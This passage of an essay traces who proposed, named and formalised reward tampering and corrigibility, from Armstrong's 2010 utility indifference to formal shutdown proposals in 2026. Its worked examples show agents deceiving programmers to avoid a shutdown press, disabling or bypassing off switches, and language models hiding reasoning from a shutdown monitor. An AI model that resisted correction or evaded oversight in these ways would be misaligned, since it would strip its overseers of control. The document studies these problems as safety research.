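The second condition requires a known obstacle that was on record before anyone removed it, and the evidence for one is weak. Wheeler wrote in his notebook that he did not know what to integrate over, but nobody seems to have left a similar complaint that they couldn't make progress on wireheading without a definition. Lenat dealt with H59 by protecting some code, and OpenAI's researchers could see without a theorem that their boat was going in circles. Everitt and colleagues did identify an obstacle when they wrote that it had not always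 been clear what safety property earlier methods provided, or under what assumptions. They named Hibbard's method and one by Orseau and Stuart Armstrong. But they wrote this in the same paper that offered the solution, and formalisers are rarely the best judges of how much people needed their work. The conflicting predictions of 2005 and 2008 are better evidence because both were on record beforehand, although it is not clear that the conflict kept anyone from making progress.

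The third condition is acceptance by others, and each definition has done fairly well with a different group. Ring and Orseau won a prize from researchers interested in AIXI. The corrupt-reward MDP became the basis of REALab, a framework for experiments on tampering, though Kumar, who led that work, was one of Everitt's co-authors. The 2022 definition has the clearest outside support, in the proof where it is called canonical. None became what everybody calculates with, unlike DeWitt's inner product in Wheeler's circle.

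### Was there a proposer?

Merton's distinction between adumbrations, anticipations and rediscoveries helps sort the candidates. Olds, Milner and Niven provided an image and a name, which at most foreshadowed the idea of reward tampering. Lenat anticipated it, because he described a program falsifying its own evaluation and explained why safeguards inside the program would fail, but he did not develop the argument further.

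Yudkowsky has a stronger claim than any of them to the idea that a capable reward-maximiser would seize its reward channel. According to LessWrong's summary, his post was about AIXI in particular and concluded that training through the channel would fail, which is the most important consequence for safety. However, the summary's writer already knew about the delusion box when calling his argument similar to it. Hutter also has a claim, because Everitt and colleagues cite a page of his 2005 book on AIXI for the same problem under the name "reward hacking". He and Yudkowsky may therefore have raised it independently in the same year.

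The answer also depends on which idea is meant. Yudkowsky and Hutter could be credited with the claim that an agent would take over its reward signal, and Schmidhuber with the problem of an agent that can rewrite its reward function. Someone else first noticed that an agent could satisfy a badly chosen reward without tampering. That person probably lived before computers, since Skalse and colleagues' examples include universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective. Nobody could have divided the credit this way before 2019, because all three ideas shared the same few names.

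## 2010 to 2021: who conceived, named and first formalised corrigibility

The origins of corrigibility are easier to trace than those of reward tampering, because most of the people involved left dated texts. Oddly, a formal result came first. Stuart Armstrong proved a theorem about one part of the problem in 2010, Robert Miles suggested the name in May 2014, and the paper that explained the general idea came out that October.

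### Armstrong's detonator

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined an AI whose motivations nobody fully understands and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI if it turns against people. A clever AI would first take control of the detonator or the person holding it. Armstrong wrote that this problem had already been noted, and cited a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and a forthcoming one he was writing with three others. He added a way to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

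His forum post on the same idea, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, gives a numerical example. An AI that has decided to defect can first take control of the person who could blow it up, or it can leave them alone. Taking control complicates the plan, so it has a 2% chance of failing for reasons other than the explosives, compared with 1% if the AI leaves the person alone. If a person left alone would set off the explosives 90% of the time, and the AI values success at 1 and everything else at 0, then leaving the person alone is worth 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 and taking control is worth 0.98. If the AI's utility function is changed so that being blown up is also worth 1, leaving the person alone is worth 0.99, slightly more than taking control. The AI still defects, but it no longer stops the person from blowing it up.

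In this example it is easy to set the two utilities equal, because there are only a few outcomes. Armstrong's mathematical version works for a utility function u that is too complicated for anyone to understand. Let X be an event with two possible results, 1 for an explosion and 0 for none. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X, and call those with an explosion E₁ and those without one E₀. In each world ω in E₁, the AI's new utility is

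v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀),

where U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities of the two groups, weighted by probability. All other worlds keep their old utility. The average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), which equals U(E₀). The AI therefore expects the same utility with or without an explosion, and has nothing to gain by changing the odds.

Armstrong wanted X to be something like a quantum measurement, so that its probability would stay fixed. Pressing the detonator would trigger the measurement, which would nearly always set off the explosives. He also warned that an AI able to redesign itself might undermine the arrangement.

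### Two objections from 2010

Readers of Armstrong's forum post raised two objections that came up again in the 2015 paper. One reader pointed out, and Armstrong agreed, that the modified AI would act as if it were certain that the explosion would not happen. The reader thought that, because people might have other ways to shut it down, such an AI would still appear cooperative until it could survive all of them.

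Another reader proposed a trick with a lottery. A player has a 1% chance of gaining 99 and otherwise loses 1, so the ticket's expected value is 0.01 × 99 − 0.99 × 1 = 0. But suppose the player is indifferent to dying and arranges to be killed after a loss. The player then survives only by winning, so survival is worth 99. If death is worth the same as survival, the plan seems to guarantee a value of 99.

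Armstrong replied that his definition only compares worlds with the same history up to X. By the time the explosives go off, the player has already lost the lottery, so being blown up is worth −1, the same as surviving with a losing ticket. The reader accepted this and apologised for not carefully reading the part outside the formalism.

*What is the mathematical implementation of indifference?*, a forum comment under one of Yudkowsky's posts, attributed the indifference method to Armstrong and explained that an AI expecting 751 from some outcome would also value being destroyed at 751. Indifference therefore had a proposer, a definition and a theorem before anyone had named the broader goal it served.

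### A name from a Facebook thread

The early history of that broader goal, an AI that accepts correction in general, is poorly documented. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in a 2017 post, also called *Corrigibility*, that he believed Yudkowsky had introduced the concept to AI and Miles had named it. Yudkowsky has referred to concepts "previously discussed at MIRI", and those discussions could have involved other people. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky gave a date for them.

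The first firm date is May 2014, when Yudkowsky asked on Facebook for help naming the concept. Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, replied that he would call it "Corrigible Reasoning". He used "corrigible" in its dictionary sense, "capable of being corrected, rectified, or reformed", and pointed out that AIs without this property would be incorrigible. The thread is good evidence that Yudkowsky had the concept before it had this name, but much weaker evidence of how far he or anyone else had developed it.

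### What counts as corrigible

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong published the first full account of corrigibility in the paper that MIRI released in October 2014 and presented at a workshop the following January. They called an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and listed four minimum requirements. The agent must let its programmers change it or turn it off, and preferably help them. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

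Soares and colleagues also explained why two obvious remedies would fail. One is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, so that it has a reason to learn from people. But its programmers might tell it to maximise people's internal satisfaction, expecting to complain if it does something alarming. The agent might then study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The other remedy is to penalise deception. They compared penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. An agent that wants to mislead its programmers would look for ways to do it that fall outside the definition of deception, and the researchers thought nobody should build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is expected to find nothing.

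### Five desiderata for a shutdown button

The general idea was too vague to formalise, so they studied a small part of it. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and asked for a utility function that satisfies five desiderata:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
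4. It has an incentive to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent takes an action, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees whether they pressed it before taking a second action. The programmers have two utility functions, U_N for the normal goal, which may contain mistakes, and U_S for shutting down. The simplest way to combine them is to use U_S if the programmers press the button and U_N if they don't.

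Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if the button stays unpressed and 1 if someone presses it, with even odds. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. It gains 9 by preventing a press, so it has a strong reason to interfere. If deceiving the programmers cuts the chance of a press to 10% but lowers the utility of its normal work from 10 to 8, its expected utility is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3. Deceiving them is then the better choice, and would be for any reduction smaller than 4.

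Making shutdown more attractive creates the opposite problem. If shutting down is worth 20, an honest agent expects 15. An agent that gives up 2 points of normal work to raise the chance of a press to 90% expects 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.8. An agent that cannot reach the button might do something harmful so that the programmers press it.

Soares and colleagues stated both problems as theorems. To do so they had to describe manipulation mathematically. Write v_N(a) for what action a is worth if nobody presses the button, and P(press | a) for the chance that someone does. Their manipulative action a⁻ is worse than some default action a* for the normal goal but makes a press less likely:

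v_N(a⁻) < v_N(a*) and P(press | a⁻) < P(press | a*).

They proved that the agent prefers a⁻ if the utility of shutting down is low enough, and prefers an action that makes a button press more likely if that utility is high enough. They did not claim that the inequalities define manipulation, and the inequalities cover some innocent behaviour as well as some manipulation. For example, an agent might take extra care to make sure a machine it builds is corrigible, and the programmers might be reassured and leave the button alone. That action satisfies both inequalities, though nobody would call it manipulative.

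### Compensating the agent

In the first example, setting the value of shutting down to exactly 10 would remove both incentives. But the right number depends on what the agent expects from its normal work, and that changes. If the agent wins a lottery, for instance, it suddenly has more to lose from being shut down. Soares and colleagues therefore adapted Armstrong's method to recalculate the compensation for every first action a:

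f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

Here E means the expected value, and the agent receives f(a) in addition to U_S if someone presses the button. In the example, f is 10 − 1 = 9, so a press is worth 1 + 9 = 10, the same as no press. If deceiving the programmers reduces the value of no press from 10 to 8, f falls to 8 − 1 = 7 and a press is also worth 1 + 7 = 8. The agent therefore gets 10 if it is honest and 8 if it deceives them, however likely a press is.

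This satisfies desideratum 1. The agent gets the same 9 points whatever it does after a press, so it still shuts down, the second action that U_S ranks highest. It also satisfies desideratum 5, at least on paper, because until someone presses the button the agent behaves exactly like one that pursues the normal goal and is sure nobody will press it. The reader had noticed this certainty in 2010, and it causes the remaining failures.

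Desideratum 4 fails when the agent builds something. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It can make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, or it can leave out that feature and work very slightly faster:

| Design | Value if unpressed | Value if pressed | Compensation | Value if pressed, after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery stops | 10 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
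| Machinery keeps going | 10.1 | −1000 | 1010.1 | 10.1 |

The agent chooses the second design to gain a tenth of a point, even though the result scores disastrously on U_S. Soares and colleagues proved that it would do so however small the gain and however large the loss. The compensation formula subtracts U_S, so anything that makes shutdown go worse raises the compensation by the same amount. The LessWrong wiki's article on *Utility indifference* credits Yudkowsky and Fallenstein with the argument that a closely related formula is flawed, and summarises the lesson as "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

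Desideratum 3 fails in an example with a coin. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. Desideratum 2 fails in the reverse case, where an existing arm presses the button after heads. The button then stays unpressed only after tails, so the situation is worth 0. The agent can raise this to 5 by removing the arm, which prevents a press.

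This is the lottery trick from the 2010 comments. Armstrong's original definition avoids it by comparing an explosion after tails only with survival after tails. Both would be worth 0, so the arm would add nothing to the 5 points from watching. The 2015 formula groups all the worlds that follow the same first action, so good luck in some of them offsets a press in the others.

### Where the 2015 paper left the problem

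Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be fixable. The agent behaves as if pressing the button after bad news could stop the bad news from happening, so a better way of reasoning about the consequences of its actions might help. The machinery problem looked harder because desiderata 4 and 5 conflict. An agent that pursues its normal goal as well as possible will not use any resources to keep its creations easy to shut down. But telling it to preserve shutdown above everything else could lead it to waste enormous resources on repeatedly checking that it can still be turned off.

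Even the meaning of "shut down" was unclear. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped all its machinery at once, but dismantling everything safely could take days. The authors concluded that no solution yet existed, and suggested that one might require giving up utility functions altogether.

Armstrong's second paper at the same conference, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), applied indifference to agents that learn their values from people and might otherwise manipulate what they are taught. According to Soares and colleagues, his version avoids the problem with the machinery but still leads agents to take bad gambles because they act on false beliefs. Armstrong traced the idea to his 2010 report. The corrigibility paper does not mention Miles, and it cites only Armstrong's 2015 paper, as "forthcoming" and under a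 slightly different title, so someone who relied on its references would date indifference five years too late.

Author order also affects who gets the credit. MIRI's *New paper* (2014), which announced the report, names Yudkowsky first among the report's authors. The report itself lists Nate Soares first, so later authors cite it as "Soares et al.", which omits the names of Yudkowsky and Armstrong, the two people with the best-documented earlier claims.

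### The exchange of 2021

In 2021 Koen Holtman, who had written a mathematical paper on corrigibility two years earlier, posted an overview of the subject on the Alignment Forum. He wrote that Robert Miles had coined the term and that the 2015 paper had introduced it to the field. Yudkowsky asked in the comments why Holtman credited Miles, and said he remembered coining the word himself after brainstorming, possibly at a MIRI workshop. He added that his memory of his own life was worryingly fallible.

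Another commenter was 94% sure that the word came from Miles and went to look for the Facebook thread. The link to Miles's comment settled the matter. Yudkowsky agreed that Miles had invented the word, but said it was worth distinguishing inventing a concept from searching for a name. He suggested describing corrigibility as "a name suggested by Robert Miles to denote concepts previously discussed at MIRI", and Holtman changed his text accordingly. Miles himself said that he wouldn't say he had coined the word and had just suggested the name.

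Holtman's original sentence accurately credited Miles with the term, but many readers would assume that he also had the idea. The new wording prevents that misreading. It also credits the concept to MIRI as a whole, whereas Christiano had credited it to Yudkowsky. Nobody in this part of the discussion mentioned Armstrong, whose theorem predated Miles's suggestion by four years.

Yudkowsky explained that he usually tries not to enforce this sort of credit. He wrote that it would look bad if people traced to him all the concepts he had invented, because the truth about how much of the field he invented "does not look good for the field or for humanity's prospects". He still thought that outright errors should be corrected. This recalls Merton's biographers of scientists supposedly indifferent to priority, because Yudkowsky makes a large claim to priority while explaining why he seldom makes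 such claims. His worry is reasonable, because a field that owes most of its ideas to one person probably has too few people in it. But if he has left other errors alone for this reason, he gets too little credit in the published record, and outsiders cannot tell how much is missing.

Bergmann's complaint to Wheeler about the "DeWitt equation" was similar in tone. In the letter, quoted by Blum and colleagues, he said he would be unhappy if a squabble about priority upset anyone, and he asked Wheeler to tell him of any facts that contradicted his account. His letter was private and did not change the equation's name. Because Yudkowsky commented in public, someone could find the document that showed he was wrong about the word, and Holtman could correct the text.

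### Three conditions applied to the 2015 paper

The first condition, that the bare statement was already available, holds for part of the idea. Omohundro had argued in 2008 that most advanced systems would protect their goals, and Armstrong treated the danger to the detonator as common knowledge in 2010. The wider notion of an agent that helps people correct it seems to have had no dated public statement before the Facebook thread. This case differs from the physics because Yudkowsky and Armstrong both helped to propose the ideas and co-authored the paper that formalised them, so each gets a share of the credit even if it all goes to that paper.

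Corrigibility also has a fairly good candidate for the second condition, a known obstacle. Armstrong had warned in print in 2010 that indifference might not survive in an AI that redesigns itself, and the machinery example expresses much the same worry precisely. Nothing so clear was on record for reward tampering. However, the obstacle hindered one proposed remedy and did not stop people from discussing corrigibility or seeing why it mattered.

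The third condition is not met, because Soares and colleagues showed exactly where the obstacle was but did not remove it. They call the problem "wide-open" in their abstract. In this respect their paper is more like Wheeler's notebook of May 1964, where he asked what to integrate over, than DeWitt's reply in June.

Other researchers did take up the list of desiderata. Nayebi (2026), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, paraphrases all five in the first definition of a formal paper and credits Soares and colleagues with using them to articulate the intuition behind corrigibility. This credits them with describing well what a solution would have to do, and people could still test their own designs against that description long after the 2015 formula had failed.

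## 2016 to 2026: rival formal definitions of corrigibility

Soares and colleagues ended their paper by suggesting that corrigibility might require giving up utility functions. Within two years, four researchers in Berkeley found a way to keep the utility function by making the agent uncertain of the function's contents. Several other formal versions followed, and their proponents have not agreed on which, if any, captures the idea.

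### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. The robot has an action in mind and can take it at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off has a value of 0.

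Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the person knows what the action is worth, allows it when it would help and blocks it when it would do harm, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. So the robot waits and leaves its off switch alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot facing a perfectly rational person never does better by bypassing that person or switching itself off. Waiting for the person's decision is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. This follows the standard result that free information cannot hurt a decision-maker, since the robot learns from the person's choice whether the action was a good idea. The agent in the 2015 paper needed compensation for being shut down because a button press gave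 it no information about its goal. The robot in the game would also have no reason to wait if the off switch worked at random.

People make mistakes, however. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e,

which turns negative when e is above about 0.43. This robot would then switch itself off, but a more confident one would override the person. If the action has a 90% chance of being good, acting at once is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11e, so the robot bypasses anyone who errs more than about 18% of the time. That is sometimes the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

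A robot that is less certain what people want is more willing to wait, but it is also worse at choosing what to propose. The designer therefore has to give up some usefulness to get more deference.

Other researchers changed the game's assumptions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a proof that, with a person of limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even a perfectly rational person may not be enough if the robot and the person know different things. In its example, a robot has some code that will delete files for a person. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the robot knows which version the code was written for:

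| Code | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the old system | 3 | −1 |
| Written for the new system | −5 | 5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the robot always asks, the person says no on the old system, where the average is −1, and yes on the new one, where it is 2, so the overall average is 1. But the robot can do better by asking only about new code and running old code without asking. The person then knows that any code the robot asks about is new, and says yes only on the new system. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Bypassing the person some of the time is best for both of them, even though neither makes a mistake.

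### Carey's objection

The off-switch game assumes that the robot's beliefs about what the person might want are correct, even if they are vague. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked what happens when a programmer gets them wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the game, in which a robot learns a person's goals from what the person does.)

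In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ describes the person's preferences and is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it about θ. In 5% of all cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so it takes an action worth −50. Even if every other case were worth 2, the maximum, the expected value would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

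Adding a shutdown button makes no difference, because the faulty robot is sure that carrying on is worth more than stopping. Hard-coding the robot to obey the button helps, because the person can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the place where the button works, it does so, and the problem returns.

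None of this contradicts the theorem, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed errors in the robot's model for future work. Still, Carey's objection seems to me to rule out the game as a full account of corrigibility, because people need a shutdown button most when the designers have made a mistake. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate over whether the approach's behaviour is a merit or a flaw.

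### Christiano's broader idea

While Carey looked for weaker assumptions, Paul Christiano broadened the informal concept. In his 2017 post he used "corrigibility" for a general disposition to help people understand an AI system, correct it and stay in control of it, of which a working off switch is only one part. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises his argument, corrigibility is a broad basin that corrects errors. An agent that is roughly corrigible helps people fix its remaining faults and so becomes more corrigible. Training that rewards deference could be enough to get an agent into the basin.

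This claim is about what happens to agents that are nearly corrigible, so a definition that sorts agents into corrigible and incorrigible cannot express it. *The Veto Variable* describes the argument as influential but not peer reviewed, and says no result yet settles whether it is right. People formalising corrigibility after 2017 had two informal ideas to choose from, and most chose the narrower one because the 2015 paper had already broken it down into a list.

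### What Holtman proved

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, returned to that list and to the method of compensating the agent for being corrected. His main example is an agent that runs a car factory and can make ten cars per step. A petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. After six steps, people decide they want no more petrol cars and press a button that changes the value of a petrol car to −2. The agent can sacrifice one car per step to lobby for a later press. In his simulations, an ordinary agent with any ability to lobby did so.

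Holtman's remedy is a single payment at the moment of the press:

f = (value of carrying on as before) − (value of working under the new rule).

Suppose for simplicity that the factory runs forever and that γ = 0.9, the discount factor Holtman used. Making petrol cars at the old rate would be worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, and making electric ones is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. The payment makes up the difference of 100, so the agent expects 200 whether or not anyone presses the button, and it stops lobbying.

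This formula is close to the one that failed in 2015, but Holtman changed the model around it. The earlier utility function sat outside the world, where nothing could alter it, while Holtman put the reward function inside the world, so the agent could lose it. Holtman proved that the agent has a reason to protect the part that governs its behaviour after a button press. The protection has limits, as in one simulation where an imaginary cat offers the agent free petrol cars to delete the compensation rule, and the agent refuses four cars but accepts six.

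Holtman also added a sixth desideratum, that the agent should maintain whatever equipment it will need after the button is pressed. Without this requirement, an agent that plans as if nobody will ever press the button lets its electric-car line break down. Because it plans this way, it also spends a step improving the petrol line just before the press, although it will never use the improvement.

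Holtman said in a later forum discussion that the paper proves the agent meets all six desiderata under stated conditions. The paper's own review of the evidence is more modest. It contains formal proofs of the first desideratum, that the agent obeys the button, and of the fifth, that it otherwise pursues its normal goal. The second and third, about not interfering with the button, depend on engineers ensuring that tampering takes effort or resources. If disabling the button takes neither, the agent is indifferent about doing so.

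The fourth, about building other agents, depends partly on simulations and partly on an expectation that advanced agents will prefer machines they can stop. Holtman acknowledged that the penalty after a press counts only finished petrol cars, so it gives the agent no reason to ensure that a machine producing petrol engines can be stopped. He also reported that an agent can meet all six desiderata and still lobby for other reasons.

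### Turner's charge and Holtman's reply

The 2021 discussion in which Yudkowsky asked who had coined "corrigibility" also included an argument about this paper. Holtman had linked to it as an example of designs that provably meet more of the 2015 desiderata. Yudkowsky had not read it, but said the abstract made very large claims and that he would be surprised if they held up. Alexander Turner, who was working on formal definitions of power-seeking and had read about six pages of the paper, agreed.

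Turner criticised Holtman for writing "an agent is corrigible" when he meant that the agent satisfied a formal property that might match corrigible behaviour in some situations. Turner did not think anyone knew how to begin formalising the intuitive idea, which he described as a way of thinking that defers to people because it might be flawed in ways it cannot repair itself. In his own papers, he wrote POWER in capitals to refer to the quantity he had defined, and argued separately that it resembled power in the everyday sense.

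Holtman replied that mathematicians normally use one word for both an informal idea and its mathematical version, and rely on readers to tell them apart. He had assumed in 2019 that people in the field would take "corrigibility" to mean the 2015 list. Later that year he found that the word's intuitive meaning was "all over the place", and he had since tried to avoid it in technical papers. He also suspected that his critics wanted a proof of perfect safety, which nobody could supply.

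Turner and Holtman also disagreed about the shutdown button. Turner asked how an agent could tell a person pressing it from a rock falling on it. Holtman preferred an agent that occasionally stops by accident to one that has to judge whether a press was genuine.

Holtman is right about mathematical usage, and his abstract does restrict the proof to "non-hostile universes". But Turner had the better argument about the abstract as a whole. Holtman writes there that the method "adds corrigibility to arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents", and most readers would take that as a claim about future machines. The dispute illustrates Carnap's requirement that a new concept resemble the old one, since Turner did not need to find an error in the proofs to doubt that Holtman had formalised corrigibility.

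### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey later tried to define the property that his objection had shown to be missing. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, wrote that the field still had no formal definition of corrigibility. They called their own version "shutdown instructability" and presented it as a variant, which avoids the problem Turner had raised. It has three parts:

- Obedience: the agent shuts down whenever the person asks it to.
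- Vigilance: the person asks whenever, given what they know, shutting down would be better than letting the agent continue. The agent must make sure that this remains true, for example by not deceiving them.
- Caution: shutting the agent down has an expected value of at least 0 for the person.

The third closes a loophole that would let an agent make itself so indispensable, perhaps by taking over the electricity supply, that a well-informed person would never dare to turn it off.

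Together the three conditions guarantee that having the agent has an expected value of at least 0, so it does not make the person worse off in expectation. Vigilance and obedience ensure that the agent keeps running only when that is at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is worth at least 0.

Carey and Everitt also compared obeying a person with guessing what the person wants. Suppose someone is equally likely to enjoy talking to a chatbot (worth 1) or to be better off without it (worth −1). A bot that stays honest and obeys is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A second bot manipulates the person and does the opposite of what they say, but it seems just as good because it works out their real preference and still stops when it should. If the person's values then change and they simply want the bot to obey, the second bot is worth −1, while shutting it down would be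 worth 0.

Turner suggested in 2020 that people want corrigible systems because such systems do not obstruct them if they change their minds. Michael Dennis added in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. Carey and Everitt later proved a version of both ideas, showing that an agent is obedient and keeps the person vigilant exactly when, for every change of mind that does not make the person less vigilant, the agent leaves them no worse off than shutting it down would. They credited both men by name, even though Dennis's idea came from a comment.

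Carey and Everitt's definition leaves out some kinds of manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, provided the net result was good. The definition also covers only what an agent does, whereas the 2015 definition was partly about what an agent attempts. Leaving out attempts makes it easier to test, but an agent that tries to deceive people and fails could pass. Their proposed design requires the person's true utility function as an input, and they admitted that anyone who had that would have much less need for a corrigible agent.

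### Thornley's theorem and proposal

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher of decision-making, defines the problem in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem from Thornley's paper that rests on six assumptions. The first five are fairly standard: the agent's preferences do not depend on what else is on offer, they are transitive, it prefers a higher chance of a better result, it treats equally good results as interchangeable, and it plans by working backwards from what it will do later. The sixth is that whether the agent has tampered with the button does not matter to it in itself.

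An agent that prefers staying on will therefore prevent a press whenever it can, and one that prefers being off will cause a press. Suppose staying on is worth 10, being off is worth 4, and someone will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone. Leaving it alone then has an expected value of 7. Cutting the probability to 0.1 raises that to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, while increasing it to 0.9 lowers it to 4.6. The agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between being on and being off.

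Thornley proposed giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it prefers one possible future to another only if they last equally long. This is different from indifference, because an agent that is indifferent between a short run and a long one would prefer the long one if it came with an extra coin, while Thornley's agent would still have no preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, but starts from the assistance-game approach and states its requirements differently.

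Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents on this principle in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the run longer. They scored each agent on neutrality, which is highest when it chooses every length equally often, and on usefulness, which compares the coins it collected with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

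Thorstad objects that such an agent can waste almost any opportunity. Suppose an agent can collect at most 1 coin in a short run and 100 in a long one. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. Yet the neutral agent gets the maximum usefulness score, 0.5 × 1/1 + 0.5 × 100/100 = 1. Cullen and colleagues acknowledged that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. But an agent that is neutral about how long it runs will sometimes stop when continuing would have been better for everyone, and it is hard to see how training could avoid this without giving up the principle.

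### Nayebi's ordered objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gave up the single utility function that Soares and colleagues had doubted. He first proved that no single reward function satisfies all five of the 2015 desiderata in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut down and receive nothing from then on, or rewire its reward to a constant more than twice the best ordinary reward, and some catastrophes carry a positive reward.

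His alternative has five objectives, in order of priority: waiting for the person's approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible side effects, and doing the task. Each has a weight, and the weights differ enough that success at the task cannot make up for a failure higher in the list. For example, if waiting has a weight of 2 and scores +1, while acting without permission scores −1, the weighted difference is 4. If the task has a weight of 0.01 and its value ranges from −10 to +10, it can change the total by at most 0.2.

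Nayebi proved that, with suitable weights, an agent of this kind satisfies four of the desiderata in a one-round version of the off-switch game. A further theorem covers the remaining one, which concerns building other agents and needs more than one round. If the agent learns the objectives imperfectly, the chance of a violation in a single round is at most proportional to the size of the errors.

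Part of the one-round result follows almost directly from the definition, because the designer rewards the agent for waiting. Much of the remaining difficulty is in measuring honesty and side effects correctly in a real system, which Nayebi describes as an ordinary machine-learning problem. That may be optimistic, because an agent that has learned a slightly wrong idea of honesty closely resembles Carey's robot with the wrong sign. Nayebi also proved that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever violate corrigibility.

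### Hudson's transformed goals

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) defined corrigibility as a property of goals. Roughly, a goal is corrigible if an agent pursuing it would behave the same way even if it knew that official updates would never change that goal, so the agent has nothing to gain by blocking updates.

Hudson then showed how to convert almost any goal into a corrigible one. The first step is to let the agent refuse updates without penalty, so that it has no reason to spend effort on preventing them by other means. The second step is to reward each action according to what it would have been worth if the agent had refused, and to add a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses an action, and cares only about the immediate reward.

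Suppose an agent is heading for a target worth 10. The direct route takes it past a spot where it has a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown request. A detour lets it disable such requests first, at a cost of 1. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

| Route | Shutdown requests | Original value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Direct | Accept | 5 | 10.1 |
| Detour | Refuse | 9 | 9 |
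| Detour | Accept | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent takes the direct route under both goals, but it refuses requests under the original goal and accepts them under the new one. Hudson proved that the method works for any goal that does not include preserving itself, and extended it to agents that build other agents. In experiments, the method produced the intended behaviour in grid worlds. When applied through prompts alone, it also made language models much less likely to disguise their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down.

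The method depends on the agent's predictions of what refusing would have been worth. It also does not discourage the agent from blocking updates when doing so would not set back its goal, so Hudson, like Holtman, needs disrupting the shutdown mechanism to set back that goal at least slightly. One advantage over the off-switch game, which works only if the agent is already trying to do what a person wants, is that Hudson's method starts from whatever goal the agent has, including a bad one. However, a corrigible agent with a bad goal can still do harm before anyone corrects it.

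### Does every shutdown matter?

Thorstad's June 2026 paper questions how much of this work is necessary. He argues that resisting shutdown is not always bad. In his view, the case for existential risk from AI depends only on the narrower problem of building an agent that shuts down on request when its actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe, does not try to prevent such requests, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He drops the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, because encouraging shutdown might be good when the agent is about to cause a catastrophe.

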